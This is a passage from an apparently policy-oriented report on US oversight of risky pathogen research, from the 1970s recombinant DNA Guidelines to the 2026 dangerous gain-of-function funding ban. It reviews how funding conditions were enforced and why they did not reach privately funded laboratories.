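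Institutions would handle less serious incidents themselves, but NIH's table isn't entirely clear about which incidents those are. It lists animal bites at BL2 among the incidents that need not be reported to NIH, but a bite from a mouse carrying dengue could also be a potential laboratory infection, which must be reported.

The public can currently request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the draft, institutions would have to post every report online, including those that don't go to NIH. A new national center would also collect confidential, voluntary reports of near misses. To encourage these reports, NIH would promise not to use them for enforcement if nobody was infected and nothing escaped.

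The draft would allow quicker review of some low-risk work by letting one committee member, or a small group, approve it on the IBC's behalf. This includes work with genetically modified Group 1 agents or unmodified Group 2 agents. A study of ordinary dengue, which the Guidelines don't cover today, could qualify for this quicker review, but a study of the fluorescent version would still go to the whole committee. The IBC could also lower containment for Group 2 agents without asking NIH.

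The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and NIH had not published a final version by early December, so the 2024 Guidelines still apply. The new policy would take effect six months after final publication, which means mid-2027 at the earliest. Compliance would remain a term of award, and NIH still could not enforce the policy at institutions it doesn't fund. NIH asked commenters how it might encourage those institutions to comply voluntarily.

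## Dual-use research policies from 2012 to the 2026 funding ban

The NIH Guidelines deal mainly with accidents. Since 2012 the federal government has set separate conditions for research that someone could misuse, or that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The first conditions followed a dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted these among the most controversial experiments in the history of dual-use research. The government has since repeatedly changed which research the conditions cover and what they require.

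| Document | What triggers the duty | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | A federally funded project uses one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could have one of seven listed effects | The agency paying for the project reviews it |
| 2014 policy | A project at a federally funded institution uses one of the same 15 agents and toxins | The researcher flags the project, a committee at the institution reviews it, and the institution informs the government if it is DURC |
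| 2017 guidance | A proposal is likely to create or use a pathogen enhanced so that it could cause a pandemic | The funding department reviews the proposal before deciding whether to pay |
| 2024 policy | A project falls within a much longer list of agents and experiments, or involves a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | The researcher, the institution and the agency each assess the project |
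| Executive Order 14292 (May 2025) | An agency is funding research that might be DGOF | The agency suspends the funding, and the White House science office writes a new policy |
| July 2026 policy | A project with any biological agent could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | The researcher attests, the institution reviews, an independent body advises, and agencies refuse to fund DGOF |

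The 2012 policy required agencies to review projects they were already funding. In 2014 the government made institutions responsible for the first review, which also covered work funded by others if the institution received federal money for life sciences research. But both policies covered only a short list of agents. The virologist in the dengue example might want to grow the virus alongside human antibodies to find out which mutations let it escape them. Neither policy would have required a review, however dangerous the new variant might be, because dengue wasn't on the list.

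The 2017 guidance recommended that departments judge a pathogen by what it could do rather than by its name. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued its own rules that December. They governed how HHS decided whether to fund such experiments, so they didn't affect a laboratory that never applied for HHS funding.

In May 2024 the White House combined the two approaches in one policy. More studies would need special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal. COGR, an association of research universities, complained of substantial new burdens. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but wanted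 the government to publish more about the risky research it reviewed.

Institutions had a year, until May 6, 2025, to prepare for the 2024 policy. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research in the meantime. The order also suspended federal funding for potential DGOF research. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording was so broad that it could stop useful, low-risk work. OSTP missed its deadline by more than ten months.

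### What the 2026 policy bans

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It bars federal agencies from funding DGOF, which it defines as research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules
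2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues the agent can infect
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent

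The research must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example through an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a crop disease that closes export markets.

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Those effects led only to a review, and only for research on 15 agents and toxins, whereas the outcomes now lead to a funding ban that is not limited to listed agents. A biological agent can be any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that harms people, animals, plants or equipment.

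The policy puts "potential DGOF" in a separate category, for research that could have one of these outcomes and seriously harm society. Agencies can fund it only after an independent review confirms that it isn't DGOF. A project has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood." A project with a "substantial risk" of the same outcome would fall under the ban, but the policy doesn't define that phrase.

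In the antibody experiment, the virologist is looking for a virus that evades an immune response, which is one of the seven outcomes. NIH could therefore fund the experiment only if the new variant couldn't seriously harm society, and experts might disagree about that. The drafters added that reviewers should weigh any benefit for vaccines and drugs against the possible harm, but didn't explain how.

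The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. Agencies can fund other risky research abroad only after assessing the threat and the quality of local oversight.

### From proposal to funding decision

To apply for NIH funding for the antibody experiment, the virologist must first decide whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. Everyone who seeks federal life sciences funding must do this. Most will presumably submit a negative attestation, stating that their work is neither. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

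If the virologist thinks the experiment might be DGOF or potential DGOF, the university's institutional review entity has to help analyze its risks and benefits before the virologist submits the application. This committee has at least five members, all with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The university can choose whether to include local residents and members of its IBC.

If NIH is considering funding the project, the committee and the virologist prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must include changes that would keep the experiment from becoming DGOF, and safeguards such as tighter cybersecurity or limits on who can enter the laboratory.

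NIH sends the assessment and plan to a single government-wide review body, whose members come from fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days for an expedited review in an emergency or a case critical to national security. NIH then makes the decision.

After an award, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the work may have become DGOF, the virologist must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

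The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. If it audited a random 25% every year, a false attestation would have a one in four chance of being audited. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit very few. Auditors who read proposals would also struggle to find an experiment that a researcher had left out.

### Penalties and the False Claims Act

Agencies can respond to a violation by immediately revoking current funding and barring the recipient from federal life sciences funds for up to five years. They may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. These rules put more of a university's money at risk than the NIH Guidelines do, and come close to the harshest case in the compliance model. Failing to recognize and report unexpected DGOF can be a violation even if the researcher did not lie.

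The False Claims Act creates a different risk because it lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. By January 2027, agencies should require every recipient of a life sciences award to confirm that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay.

In *Statement for the Record*, Jenny (2026) explained to Congress how the Justice Department applies the act to research grants. A grant application or a request to draw down funds can count as a claim. The claim can be false if the recipient broke a rule it had certified it would follow, or left out important information. The violation must be material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay. The recipient must also have shown at least reckless disregard for the truth, so negligence isn't enough.

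A university that has agreed that compliance is material will find it harder to argue otherwise in court. But the clause may not settle the matter. Jenny noted that in cases about undisclosed foreign funding, liability depends on the agency confirming that compliance was material to the specific grant.

Suppose the virologist falsely attests that a banned experiment is harmless, and NIH pays $2 million for it. NIH would have paid nothing if it had known the truth, so the government could put its damages at $2 million. The act allows it to collect three times its damages, or $6 million, plus penalties. The university might argue for a smaller amount if the government received useful research.

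The act also rewards people who report fraud. A technician who knew about the false attestation could file a lawsuit and receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, or $900,000 to $1.8 million of a $6 million recovery. The reward makes detection more likely in a laboratory that inspectors rarely visit. The technician could also file without waiting for NIH, which may be reluctant to punish a university it supports.

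Payments can be large even when nobody has been hurt. A hospital paid $7.6 million in 2024 to settle allegations that it hadn't told NIH about a researcher's foreign support, and a cancer center paid $15 million in a case about misrepresented images and data. Neither case concerned biosafety. Cybersecurity may be a closer precedent, because the government also enforces protective rules there as a condition of its money. Over five years the Justice Department settled 15 cybersecurity cases for a total of more than $73.5 million, although the two involving universities or other research institutions brought in just over $2 million.

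### Research that other people pay for

If a foundation pays for the antibody experiment instead, a university that receives federal funds for life sciences research must still evaluate the experiment against the policy's definitions. If the work is DGOF or potential DGOF, the university must report it each year to the agency that provides most of its federal life sciences funding. The agency includes the information in its own report to the White House and protects business secrets where appropriate. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's advice to clients, counts this institution-wide reach among the policy's most consequential features.

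But reporting the experiment doesn't stop it. The ban and the independent review apply only to federally funded work, and the policy merely encourages universities to develop procedures for stopping DGOF that someone else funds. The NIH Guidelines are stricter because they require the same approval for a privately funded experiment as for one that NIH funds. The policy will also require universities to adopt internal rules for "identifying and addressing" DGOF in all their life sciences research. Agencies could define "addressing" more strictly in their guidance.

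Breaches are also harder to detect in privately funded work. Researchers submit attestations only when they apply for federal money, so the audits wouldn't cover the foundation's project. The False Claims Act might fill part of this gap. If a university confirmed that it complied with the whole policy while knowingly hiding the project, its claims for payment under other grants might be false. Baer thinks it will be unclear how far the False Claims Act language reaches until agencies write the award terms.

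Under the policy, an institution with no federal funding has no duty to evaluate or report anything. It is "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may affect its eligibility for future federal funding and contracts. That might persuade a biotechnology company that hopes to sell a vaccine to the government, but not one that expects to rely on investors and private customers.

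The policy's first footnote acknowledges this limit, stating that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all DGOF research and funding by American entities. An interagency group will explore laws, regulations and other measures that could cover privately funded work. Congress considered bills on the subject in 2025, but those that GAO, the congressional watchdog, describes also relied on federal funding, so they would not have constrained a laboratory that wanted none. One would have banned research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research. Two others would have created an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk projects.

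Purely computational research is also outside the ban, unless it involves an entity of concern. A federally funded team can build software that designs new viruses and use it to design one. The ban can apply once a proposal includes plans to make the virus or modify an existing one. As Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports, the administration chose to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than ban funding for it. OSTP will convene an interagency group to do the monitoring.

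### Criticism and replies

Even some supporters of tighter controls found the 2026 policy too vague. Lipsitch thought the ways agencies might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive," according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she believed the government intended to chill all kinds of research on infectious diseases. She also objected that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article.

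Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP News he worried that broad reporting duties and severe penalties would drive scientists away from valuable work. He would rather the government invested in safer facilities and better training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The penalties give universities a reason to be overcautious. A university that wrongly treats a harmless experiment as DGOF loses that experiment, while one that wrongly treats DGOF research as harmless could lose five years of funding. Where the definition is unclear, a careful university may drop projects that the government never meant to ban.

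NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole biomedical field must assess its risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable. He also argued that funding agencies would no longer be assessing their own work. Erwin Chargaff had raised the same conflict of interest in the 1970s. The new review body partly addresses this conflict, but federal agencies set it up and still make the final funding decisions.

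*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the preparedness office within HHS, describes the policy as a single, clear standard to replace several complex and subjective ones. It adds that the government doesn't intend to impede basic or applied research or prohibit the development of essential medical products.

The policy contradicts itself in several places, which makes the claim of clarity hard to accept. It gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in one section and 120 days in another. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded research might be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding. The policy lets agencies fund potential DGOF research after review, but its definition of a risk mitigation plan rules out using the plan to allow such research.

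The policy was probably bound to become less clear once the government gave up a fixed list. A list of 15 agents is easy to check, but it would miss the dengue experiment. Still, the 2024 policy also covered far more than 15 agents, and Lipsitch had praised it for being specific.

### Implementation guidance

Agencies were supposed to settle many of these questions in guidance due by November 17, 2026, 120 days after the policy's date. It is unclear whether NIH has published its version. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries as recent as November 16, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance.

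The independent review body was due by October 18. Universities have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees, appoint the responsible official and start annual training. Agencies have until then to add the False Claims Act clause and the penalties to their awards. NIH told researchers in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had already identified as potential DGOF would stay paused until it established its own requirements.

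## How well funding conditions have been enforced in biology

The argument that government has no equivalent for AI starts from the claim that federal funding conditions secured biosafety because laboratories depended on federal money. A good test would compare the number of breaches at laboratories that needed the money with the number at similar ones that didn't. But no such comparison group exists, partly because laboratories outside the rules had no duty to report anything. The available evidence is known violations, a few surveys and some audits.

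This evidence includes only reported breaches. A short list of violations could mean that scientists followed the rules or that funders rarely found out when they didn't, so it matters how each case was discovered.

### Violations in the first years

In January 1977, NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, for carrying foreign genes. Researchers weren't allowed to use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, heard about the approval by phone and apparently didn't realize that certification was a separate step. He used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used it to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

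Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, that the breach was inadvertent at first. But by the time Ullrich confirmed in early March that he had the insulin gene, he had known for almost a month that the plasmid was uncertified. He destroyed the bacteria on March 19, after his department head discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was less safe than the uncertified one.

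The laboratory announced its success in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only when a reporter for *Science* wrote about it in September. The university and NIH investigated and took "no further action." That leniency is defensible, because the experiment posed no real danger and NIH certified pBR322 in July. The quality of the investigations is more doubtful, because a federal judge in a 1995 patent case relied on facts that neither had uncovered. The university appealed, however, and disputed some of the judge's findings.

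The San Francisco team gave up its bacteria without losing a grant. The researchers may have feared for their funding, but they also had a political reason to cooperate. Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the violation that spring might have led to a law stricter than the Guidelines.

NIH was harsher that December with Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who turned out to have broken no safety rule. NIH had no signed agreement on file for his recombinant DNA work, and it noticed only after an outside group, the Environmental Defense Fund, asked it to investigate him. According to The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977), Thomas could still spend his grant on other research, but not on recombinant DNA. The hold lasted five months, until investigators cleared him. Thomas had publicly called the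 dangers of the technique imaginary, but nobody in his laboratory said he had ignored the rules. So NIH restricted his funding over a paperwork problem, even though the San Francisco researchers lost no funding for a real breach. NIH could confirm the missing agreement from its own files, which is much easier than finding out what happens in a laboratory.

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at UCLA, broke the rules deliberately. In 1979 he asked a university committee for permission to try gene therapy on patients with sickle cell disease. In July 1980, while the committee was still undecided, he went abroad and treated two patients with thalassemia, another inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told both patients and the Israeli hospital's reviewers that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. UCLA's committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished.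 Rumors reached NIH, and its bioethicist phoned Cline, who denied them. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story that October.

NIH concluded that Cline had violated both the Guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects. It withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one of his grants and attached conditions to the others, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). Cook-Deegan writes that NIH terminated several grants, but the board's decision describes only one. Cline also needed NIH's advance approval for any further recombinant DNA project covered by the Guidelines. He had already resigned as head of his department.

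The Cline case is good evidence that a funder can punish conduct it did not pay for. Cline had used nonfederal money for part of the work, and his application for the grant he lost had proposed neither human experiments nor recombinant DNA research. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty anyway. But the prospect of losing funding had not stopped him from treating the patients. The penalties the board described applied only to Cline's own grants, so NIH avoided punishing his colleagues for something they hadn't done.

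### Surveys of biosafety committees

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that opposed biological weapons, tried to measure compliance more widely by requesting records from 439 IBCs at universities, institutes and companies. Institutions with relevant NIH funding had to make these records available to the public. Fewer than 5% of the committees provided an "adequate" level of public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

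That figure is weak evidence about laboratory safety. The survey evaluated 218 college and university committees on how they responded to a request for minutes, according to a news article that the campaign group GMWatch reposted (GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities*, 2005). The quality of a committee's minutes could differ from the quality of its reviews. Still, a committee with no minutes to send would struggle to prove that it had reviewed anything.

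NIH and the committees objected that many universities had misunderstood the Guidelines, which were broadly worded and open to several interpretations. If so, a university could break the rules without meaning to. NIH investigated the project's complaints and sent committees two memoranda explaining what it expected. In an undated letter, *rDNA Compliance Reminder*, it also warned institutions that they could lose funding and announced a program of site visits.

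The problems seem to have continued. *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a later talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, reported serious failings in the committees, based on four to five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions. The surveys suggest the funding condition was better at getting universities to set up committees than at making the committees work well.

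### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid coronavirus they had made by putting the Omicron variant's spike protein onto a strain from early in the pandemic. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while the early strain killed 100%. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But an official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind, told the news site STAT that the institute hadn't known about it in advance.

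The researchers had acknowledged NIAID grants in their paper. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that the federal money had only helped develop the tools, so it had no duty to tell NIAID. NIH looked into the matter but announced no penalty.

The NIH Guidelines covered all the university's recombinant research, regardless of who funded it, and so ensured a local review. HHS's 2017 framework for enhanced pathogens covered only research that the department might fund, so a federal review could depend on which account had paid for particular items, such as the mice.

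### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology

When several institutions share a project, it can be hard to establish who broke a condition. The National Science Foundation's inspector general's office (NSF OIG, 2021) describes a complaint that researchers had published experiments without the required biosafety approvals. Researchers at two universities had done the work. The foundation's grantee had broken no rule, because none of the experiments at his university needed approval.

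The problem was much larger for EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied diseases emerging from wildlife. In 2014 NIH began funding its research on bat coronaviruses, with the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a partner. EcoHealth was responsible for making sure the institute followed the terms of the grant.

Some of the work combined parts of different coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH added a special condition, similar to one EcoHealth had proposed. If a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send NIH the data. The rule was unusually clear, but NIH administered it badly. NIH accidentally left the condition out of the 2017 award notice, and in 2018 it restored a weaker version that required immediate notification but no automatic halt, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025).

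EcoHealth's report on the year ending in May 2019 was due that September. EcoHealth submitted it in August 2021, 11 days after NIH sent a letter saying it was overdue. One experiment in the report may have crossed the tenfold threshold, and HHS found no evidence that EcoHealth had notified NIH. EcoHealth replied that it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH's experts thought the two reports more likely described different experiments. The original laboratory notebooks might have settled the question, but the Wuhan institute, which had them, never handed them over.

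The penalties came slowly, the last of them more than five years after the report was due. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020, while reviewing allegations that the pandemic virus had escaped from the Wuhan institute. It withdrew the termination that July, after EcoHealth appealed, and suspended the project instead. In August 2022 it ended the Wuhan institute's share. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025 it barred the organization and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

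HHS wrote its memorandum to justify excluding EcoHealth, so it is one side's account. The department's inspector general concluded in a January 2023 audit that NIH, as well as EcoHealth, had failed to monitor the awards effectively and had missed opportunities to oversee the research.

EcoHealth was a nearly ideal target for a funding condition because it had several federal grants and a numerical limit to follow. Even so, if NIH read the experiment correctly, EcoHealth did not give the simple notification the condition required. The condition did give NIH a right to see the Wuhan institute's records, but NIH could enforce that right only by stopping payment. The closest scrutiny came after a pandemic and during a congressional investigation, circumstances few grant recipients will ever face.

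### The 2025 suspensions

The government moved much faster under Executive Order 14292 of May 5, 2025. On June 18, NIH announced that it would immediately suspend support for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and accept no requests for exceptions. It gave grantees until June 30 to search their own projects for DGOF work the agency had missed (NIH's *Implementation Update*, 2025).

By mid-July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. *Science* obtained a letter in which NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged 172 more for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organization that relayed the reporting, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. Most of these used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. Some were meant to weaken the bacterium.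 NIH had flagged 12 under the part of the order that covers making an agent resistant to treatment.

*The Washington Post* reported that Memoli overrode NIH experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had judged safe. In a post on X, reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff had been asked to list projects that might be DGOF but had "inappropriately" decided which ones really were and shortened the list. Memoli ordered a pause for the full list, pending a final decision.

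According to both accounts, NIH paused research that its own staff did not consider dangerous. A broad pause can be a sensible precaution if officials resolve the doubtful cases quickly. But the policy meant to resolve them came more than ten months late, and even then NIH kept potential DGOF projects paused.

The American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations, objecting that stop-work orders covered experiments tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025).

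These suspensions are the clearest evidence that withholding federal money can stop research, but they are weaker evidence that it makes research safer, because NIH wasn't responding to violations. Treatment Action Group says all the suspended awards had passed review under the existing biosafety rules, which would mean that following the rules had not protected these laboratories' funding.

NIH took about ten weeks to suspend more than 40 awards, while HHS suspended EcoHealth almost five years after its overdue report had been due. The EcoHealth case took longer partly because HHS had to gather evidence about the organization's conduct and give it a chance to respond before excluding it. NIH only had to put the tuberculosis projects in a category to suspend their grants.

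### Gaps in federal review

A funder can also enforce a condition by refusing to fund a dangerous proposal. Under the 2017 framework, agencies had to send HHS any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. HHS then made a recommendation, which the funding agency could reject. Between 2017 and January 2023, HHS reviewed only three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

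The low number might mean that few scientists proposed risky work, or that agencies referred too little of it. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), HHS's policy didn't make clear how the department reviewed and approved proposals. GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" so that agencies would apply the same test, and that it publish more about who conducted the reviews and how (Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*). Without a definition, agencies had considerable freedom to decide that their own projects needed no outside review. NIAID, for example, decided that the framework didn't apply to EcoHealth's renewed grant in 2019.

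The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on this kind of research, was more positive about the reviewers, finding that they appeared to have the right expertise. But in its 2023 report, the board called for more transparency to earn public trust and pointed out that no similar system covered enhanced animal or plant pathogens. It also wanted the US to support such research abroad only where oversight was equivalent. The 2026 policy addresses part of this criticism, since it covers animal and plant agents and requires agencies to assess foreign oversight.

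HHS had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The department also did not always share important information about its risk reviews with the public, although some of its officials favored doing so. Federal agencies had a better record on GAO's wider advice about pathogen research, implementing 49 of its 58 recommendations from the previous decade.

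One of GAO's unmet recommendations was that a single federal body evaluate high-containment laboratories across the country, including the risks from privately funded work on pathogens with pandemic potential. Without that evaluation, the government can't estimate the total risk from these laboratories or tell how much its funding conditions have reduced it.

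## Why the rules did not reach privately funded biology

The problem of privately funded research came up almost as soon as biology had rules. In July 1976, weeks after NIH issued its Guidelines, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to look for ways to apply them to every researcher in the country. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which looked for existing laws that might make this possible.

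According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 study for Congress, the committee found several laws that could cover part of the work but none that clearly covered all of it. The Toxic Substances Control Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over new "chemical substances," but the agency's head doubted that a living bacterium was one, because then every living thing would be. A public health law looked more promising because it let the health secretary make any regulations needed to stop communicable disease from spreading. In November 1976, two environmental groups petitioned the secretary to use it. Others argued that the department would first have to show a connection between recombinant DNA and human disease, and the department never issued any such regulations.

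The committee therefore recommended a new law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, by Talbot's count. Norman Latker, a government patent lawyer, told universities that the administration's bill would make laboratories register each project before starting it, whether the money was public or private (*Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*). One Senate bill and one House bill got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

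Scientists did much to stop the proposed legislation. Fredrickson recalled inviting scientific leaders to NIH in February 1977 to read passages from it, including its heavy penalties. They soon lost their indifference and appealed to Congress. New evidence also strengthened their case. At a workshop that June, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In 1980 a senator proposed a much weaker bill, which would only have required laboratories outside the Guidelines to notify the health secretary of their work. Johnson records no congressional action on it.

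### Voluntary compliance by companies

NIH invited companies to follow the rules anyway. In January 1980 it added a section to the Guidelines called "Voluntary Compliance," under which a company could register its experiments, ask NIH to check the membership of its biosafety committee, and get some protection for its trade secrets. Talbot counted 51 companies with registered committees by 1983.

In May 1979, NIH's own advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the Guidelines mandatory for institutions that NIH did not fund. But the health secretary, Joseph Califano, stayed with the voluntary plan. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds," because the committee was giving company projects a stamp of approval with no authority behind it.

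In the compliance model, a company with no federal funding has nothing to lose by ignoring a funding condition. Yet in July 1977 every company that *Chemical & Engineering News* contacted claimed to be following the Guidelines, according to an article enclosed with *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977). Probably fewer than a dozen companies were doing or planning this research at the time, most of them drug makers.

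Liability gave companies one reason to follow the Guidelines. If an engineered microbe escaped and hurt someone, a court would probably look to the Guidelines for the standard of reasonable care. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a company that had ignored them would almost surely be found negligent if the victim could prove the rest of the case. That might be hard, because a microbe is difficult to trace to its source. Insurers added to the pressure. A manager at General Electric said its insurers' requirements were one reason its research was safer than a university's.

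Companies also wanted to avoid a statute, and an accident at a firm that had flouted the rules would have brought one about fastest. Public fear had already stopped some university research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Drug makers had another reason to stay on good terms with the government, because they needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell their products. The FDA planned to require a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even one identical to a drug it had already approved.

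The rules were also cheap to follow, because the containment they required resembled what drug companies already did to keep their products free of contamination. Upjohn's laboratories exceeded the requirements for the company's next planned experiments. A research director at Abbott said that meeting the Guidelines was easy and that the time and money went into keeping records to prove compliance.

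Companies were less accommodating about disclosure. They objected to having outsiders on their biosafety committees, because an outsider who learned their research plans might jeopardize a future patent. Complying with the Guidelines could also have become expensive, because certain experiments required NIH's permission in volumes above 10 liters, far too little for manufacturing. But when companies voluntarily asked to exceed the limit to make products such as insulin and growth hormone, NIH approved the requests, so no company had to give up a valuable product to comply.

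The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no violations by industry in 1981, but NIH had few ways to find any. It could visit a plant only to gather information, and its advisory committee had no expert in industrial fermentation until that January. The office also worried that companies entering the field later might take shortcuts, because they would be trying to catch up with competitors and would not remember the years when a law seemed inevitable.

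Six years later, GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) found that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a biosafety committee. The registered companies followed the Guidelines more closely than public institutions did. For example, 73 percent of the private committees had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41 percent of the public ones. The committees' own chairpersons supplied these figures in a questionnaire, and careful companies were presumably more likely to register. The survey provides no evidence about safety at the companies that had not registered.

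### The Patent Office's offer

In January 1977 the Commerce Department tried offering companies faster patent review instead of money. The Patent Office would move applications involving recombinant DNA to the front of the queue, which could bring a patent up to six months sooner. In return, applicants doing such research had to state that it followed the NIH Guidelines.

No statute let the government require an institution to follow the rules if it took no federal money for recombinant research. Some people misread the government's offer of faster patent examination as exempting private researchers from the rules, but the Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* (1977) explained that they had no obligation to be exempted from. The government did control the order in which it examined patent applications, so it could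 ask for something in exchange for earlier examination.

The officials let applicants depart from the Guidelines where following them would reveal trade secrets or forfeit patent rights. The Guidelines called for researchers to disclose their plans to the government, which could not adequately protect those plans from further release. Release counted legally as publication, and in most other countries, publication before filing made an invention unpatentable. The Department of Commerce expected that virtually every inventor would rather wait the extra months than comply fully.

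The offer gave the government some leverage because it could withhold something companies wanted. But companies didn't depend on it, so a stricter condition would have driven them away. The offer also gave laboratories that weren't seeking a patent no reason to comply.

The Commerce Department's offer of faster patent processing for recombinant DNA inventions, made to applicants who followed the Guidelines, lasted six weeks. Califano urged the department to withdraw it. A patent lawyer for the University of Wisconsin's research foundation defended it, arguing that it effectively extended the Guidelines to private laboratories and would lead inventors to disclose their results earlier (Bremmer, *Letter from Howard W. Bremmer to the Secretary of Commerce*, 1977). On February 24, Califano and the commerce secretary announced a "temporary" suspension while the interagency committee considered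 what to do about private research (Department of Commerce, *Commerce Suspends Accelerated Processing of Patents on DNA Research Inventions*, 1977). Applications for laboratory equipment that improved safety still received faster treatment, but the suspension of the wider offer seems to have become permanent. Later editions of the Patent Office's examination manual gave priority to inventions related to the safety of recombinant DNA research, but did not require applicants to follow the Guidelines in return.

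### Cambridge makes the Guidelines law

A city can regulate a laboratory within its limits without funding it. In 1976 the Cambridge city council called for a six-month halt to the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. The members included a nurse, an engineer, a community worker and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business. No member knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few additions.

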